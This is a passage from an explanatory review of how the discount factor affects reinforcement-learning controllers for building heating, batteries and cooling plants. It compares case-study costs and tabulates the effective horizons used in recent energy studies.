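| Loses little | Bill falls as γ falls | More data, shorter episodes with a terminal value, or a lower γ |
| Loses little | Bill barely changes with γ | Better inputs, initial data or exploration |

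### A building simulator that discounted twice

Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, found a serious discount error that had little effect on cost. They trained a SAC controller on sbsim, a simulator calibrated to an office building in Mountain View, California. The controller sets the supply air and heating water temperatures every five minutes. Its reward weights comfort at 0.2, and energy cost and carbon emissions at 0.4 each.

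The simulator returned a discount of 0.9 at every step, and the learner multiplied this by its own γ of 0.99. The combined factor was 0.891, which cut the effective horizon from 8.3 hours to 46 minutes. A reward one hour away counted for 25% of its value instead of 89%.

| Controller | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| The building's usual schedule | $41.27 |
| Learner, combined γ = 0.891 | $37.18 |
| Learner, corrected to γ = 0.99 | $37.41 |
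| Learner, γ = 0.99 and comfort weight 0.4 | $38.49 |
| Learner without initial data from the schedule | $35.57 |
| Lowest temperature settings all day | $35.51 |

With the corrected discount, the cost was 23 cents higher. Li and Zhang report no repeated runs with different seeds, so the increase could be chance. With more weight on comfort, the corrected controller heated the building in advance, and the cost rose to $38.49. They conclude that a longer horizon strengthens whatever objective the reward contains and does not necessarily save energy.

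A small example shows why this is true in general. Suppose heating now reduces reward by 1 unit and prevents discomfort an hour later. That discomfort would reduce reward by 1 unit at a comfort weight of 0.2, and by 2 units at 0.4. The table gives the discounted benefit of heating in advance.

| Comfort weight | γ = 0.891 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.77 |

The benefit exceeds the cost of 1 only with the longer horizon and the higher comfort weight. The controller then earns more reward, but the energy bill also rises, so a designer who looks only at the bill would think the longer horizon made the controller worse.

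This does not fully explain the $38.49. The test day was a mild July day, and the lowest settings gave the lowest cost without any comfort violations. An exact optimiser would therefore have chosen them with either comfort weight and either discount. The pre-heating was probably a learning error, which the longer horizon and higher comfort weight made more expensive.

Most of the excess cost came from the initial training data. Before training, Li and Zhang filled the learner's memory with five days (1,440 steps) of the building's usual schedule, which heated the water to 77 °C during working hours, although 37 °C was enough. The critic first learned from these steps, which biased its estimates towards high temperatures. SAC's bonus for random actions also made it harder for the controller to settle on the lowest setting.

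When Li and Zhang started with an empty memory, the cost fell to $35.57, closing 96% of the cost gap between the original learner and the lowest settings. They list the discount correction only among the experiments with the schedule data, so this run presumably still had the 46-minute horizon. The short horizon did not hurt because the best action was the same all day. In winter, when the building needs active heating, the same discount error could matter much more.

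### The Portuguese battery

Hussain and colleagues compared three controllers on the Portuguese battery over the whole of 2023:

| Controller | Saving compared with no battery | Share of the perfect-foresight saving |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | €7,733.70 | 100% |
| Simple MPC | €7,675.47 | 99.2% |
| SAC, γ = 0.999 | −€1,283.55 | Below zero |

The MPC was about as simple as possible. It planned once a day, assumed that demand and solar output would match the previous day's, and did not correct the plan during the day. The learner charged and discharged unnecessarily, often at the wrong times.

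The euro amounts are doubtful. If €7,733.70 is 24.6% of the bill without a battery, as Hussain and colleagues state, that bill was about €31,400. But the building used 143.8 MWh, which would have cost only €28,760 even if every kilowatt-hour had cost the peak price. If the same scaling error affects every total, the percentages and the ranking still hold.

With a one-day plan and no discount, the MPC came very close to the perfect-foresight benchmark. This does not show that one day is the best horizon, because the benchmark optimiser also solved each day separately and gave no value to energy left at midnight. A longer plan could have saved more than the benchmark did.

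A simple MPC will not do this well everywhere. In *Learning Control Policies from Heterogeneous Multi-Horizon Time Series*, Yin, Tanjavooru and colleagues (2026) trained a battery controller to imitate an exact optimiser at five industrial sites. The controller achieved 62–77% of the perfect-foresight optimum, and the MPC and reinforcement learning controllers they tested did worse. The Portuguese tariff is easier because its prices are fixed in advance.

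The learner's annual bill was €9,017 higher than with perfect foresight, but this gap is weaker evidence about the discount than it may seem. Under the steady demand assumed earlier, discounting at γ = 0.999 would cost an exact optimiser at most four cents a day, or about €15 a year, so the horizon was long enough.

The horizon may have been too long for the learner. In a year-long simulation with independent noise in each reward, returns are about three times as noisy at γ = 0.999 as at 0.99. A discount factor of 0.99 would cost an exact optimiser about €325 a year, which would be worth accepting if the lower factor made learning much more reliable. Hussain and colleagues trained with only one value of γ, so we can't tell from their study whether the horizon was too long.

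They attribute the failure to three other causes: the learner had no forecasts, 500,000 training steps may have been too few, and the reward covered only immediate costs. The lack of forecasts can explain only part of the failure, because the learner knew the current price and the time of day, which is enough for a rule that charges at night and discharges at the peak. The third explanation is unconvincing because the immediate costs add up to the bill, and the critic is supposed to estimate later costs. Adding the value of future savings to every reward could count those savings twice.

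### Four cooling plants

Zhao and colleagues compared four simulated cooling systems that differ in how strongly present actions affect later costs. They also calculated a near-optimal reference for three of the systems. The table gives savings relative to a fixed setting or, for the tank, to no storage.

| System | Link between hours | Best simple rule | SAC | Near-optimal reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
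| Condenser water temperature | Weak | 1.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Chilled water temperature | Weak | 0% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Chilled water tank with demand charge | Strong | 6.3% | 7.8% | 17.4% |
| Pre-cooling of an office | Building mass | 12.0% | 5.6% | Not calculated |

For the two weakly linked systems, the reference came from a search that tried every setting in each hour and kept the one with the lowest cost for that hour, as an ideal controller with γ = 0 would. The learned controllers matched it almost exactly, so a longer horizon offered little improvement. The best rule was already within 1.3% of the reference for condenser water and 0.18% for chilled water.

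With the tank, the margin between the best rule and perfect foresight was much larger, at 11.1 percentage points. The learner obtained 45% of the total possible saving, but only about 13% of this margin. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the share of the margin, because a saving over a weak baseline can make a controller look better than it is.

The tank result also depended heavily on the seed. The run with the second of the two seeds saved only 4.0%, less than the best rule. Two seeds are too few to tell whether γ caused the difference. Zhao and colleagues do not state their γ, but the library they used sets it to 0.99 by default. With hourly decisions, that would give an effective horizon of 100 hours, more than half of the test week, so a short horizon would be unlikely to explain the missed savings.

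They also describe a way to reduce noise without lowering γ. Most of the hourly cost comes from the building's demand, which the controller cannot change. They subtracted from each hour's cost the cost of a reference controller facing the same weather and demand. The reference does not depend on the learner's actions, so the subtraction leaves the best policy unchanged. In the condenser-water case, the learner did not learn without this change.

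### Discounts in recent energy studies

Recent energy studies use effective horizons from under an hour to over ten days. The shortest deliberate choice in the table below comes from *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes a building-temperature task. The other additions are *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of power-system tasks; *EnergyBridge* (2026), a benchmark for households; *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025); and *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026), in which a battery evens out sudden changes in solar output.

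| Study and task | Step | γ | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang, office heating, before correction | 5 min | 0.891 | 46 min |
| *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, building temperature | 5–10 min | 0.9 | 50–100 min |
| *PowerZooJax*, data-centre microgrid | 5 min | 0.99 | 8.3 h |
| *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing*, solar smoothing | 1 min | 0.999 | 16.7 h |
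| *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, wind-farm storage | 1 h | 0.95 | 20 h |
| Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues, heat pump | 1 h | 0.95 | 20 h |
| *EnergyBridge*, household | 10 min | 0.995 | 33 h |
| Chen and colleagues, battery trading | 1 h | 0.99 | 100 h |
| *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, three microgrids | 1 h | 0.99 | 100 h |
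| Hussain and colleagues, commercial battery | 15 min | 0.999 | 250 h |

Only two of these ten studies, which are not a random sample, link their value of γ to the task. Hussain and colleagues wanted to preserve the weight of rewards a day away. The solar-smoothing study uses 0.999 so that the controller accounts for mistakes that leave the battery empty hours later. Most of the others just list γ among the training settings. *PowerMarketJax* (2026) bases its settings on a software library's defaults and uses γ = 0.99 in all five of its electricity markets without tuning for each. Liebeskind and colleagues, by contrast, tried several values.
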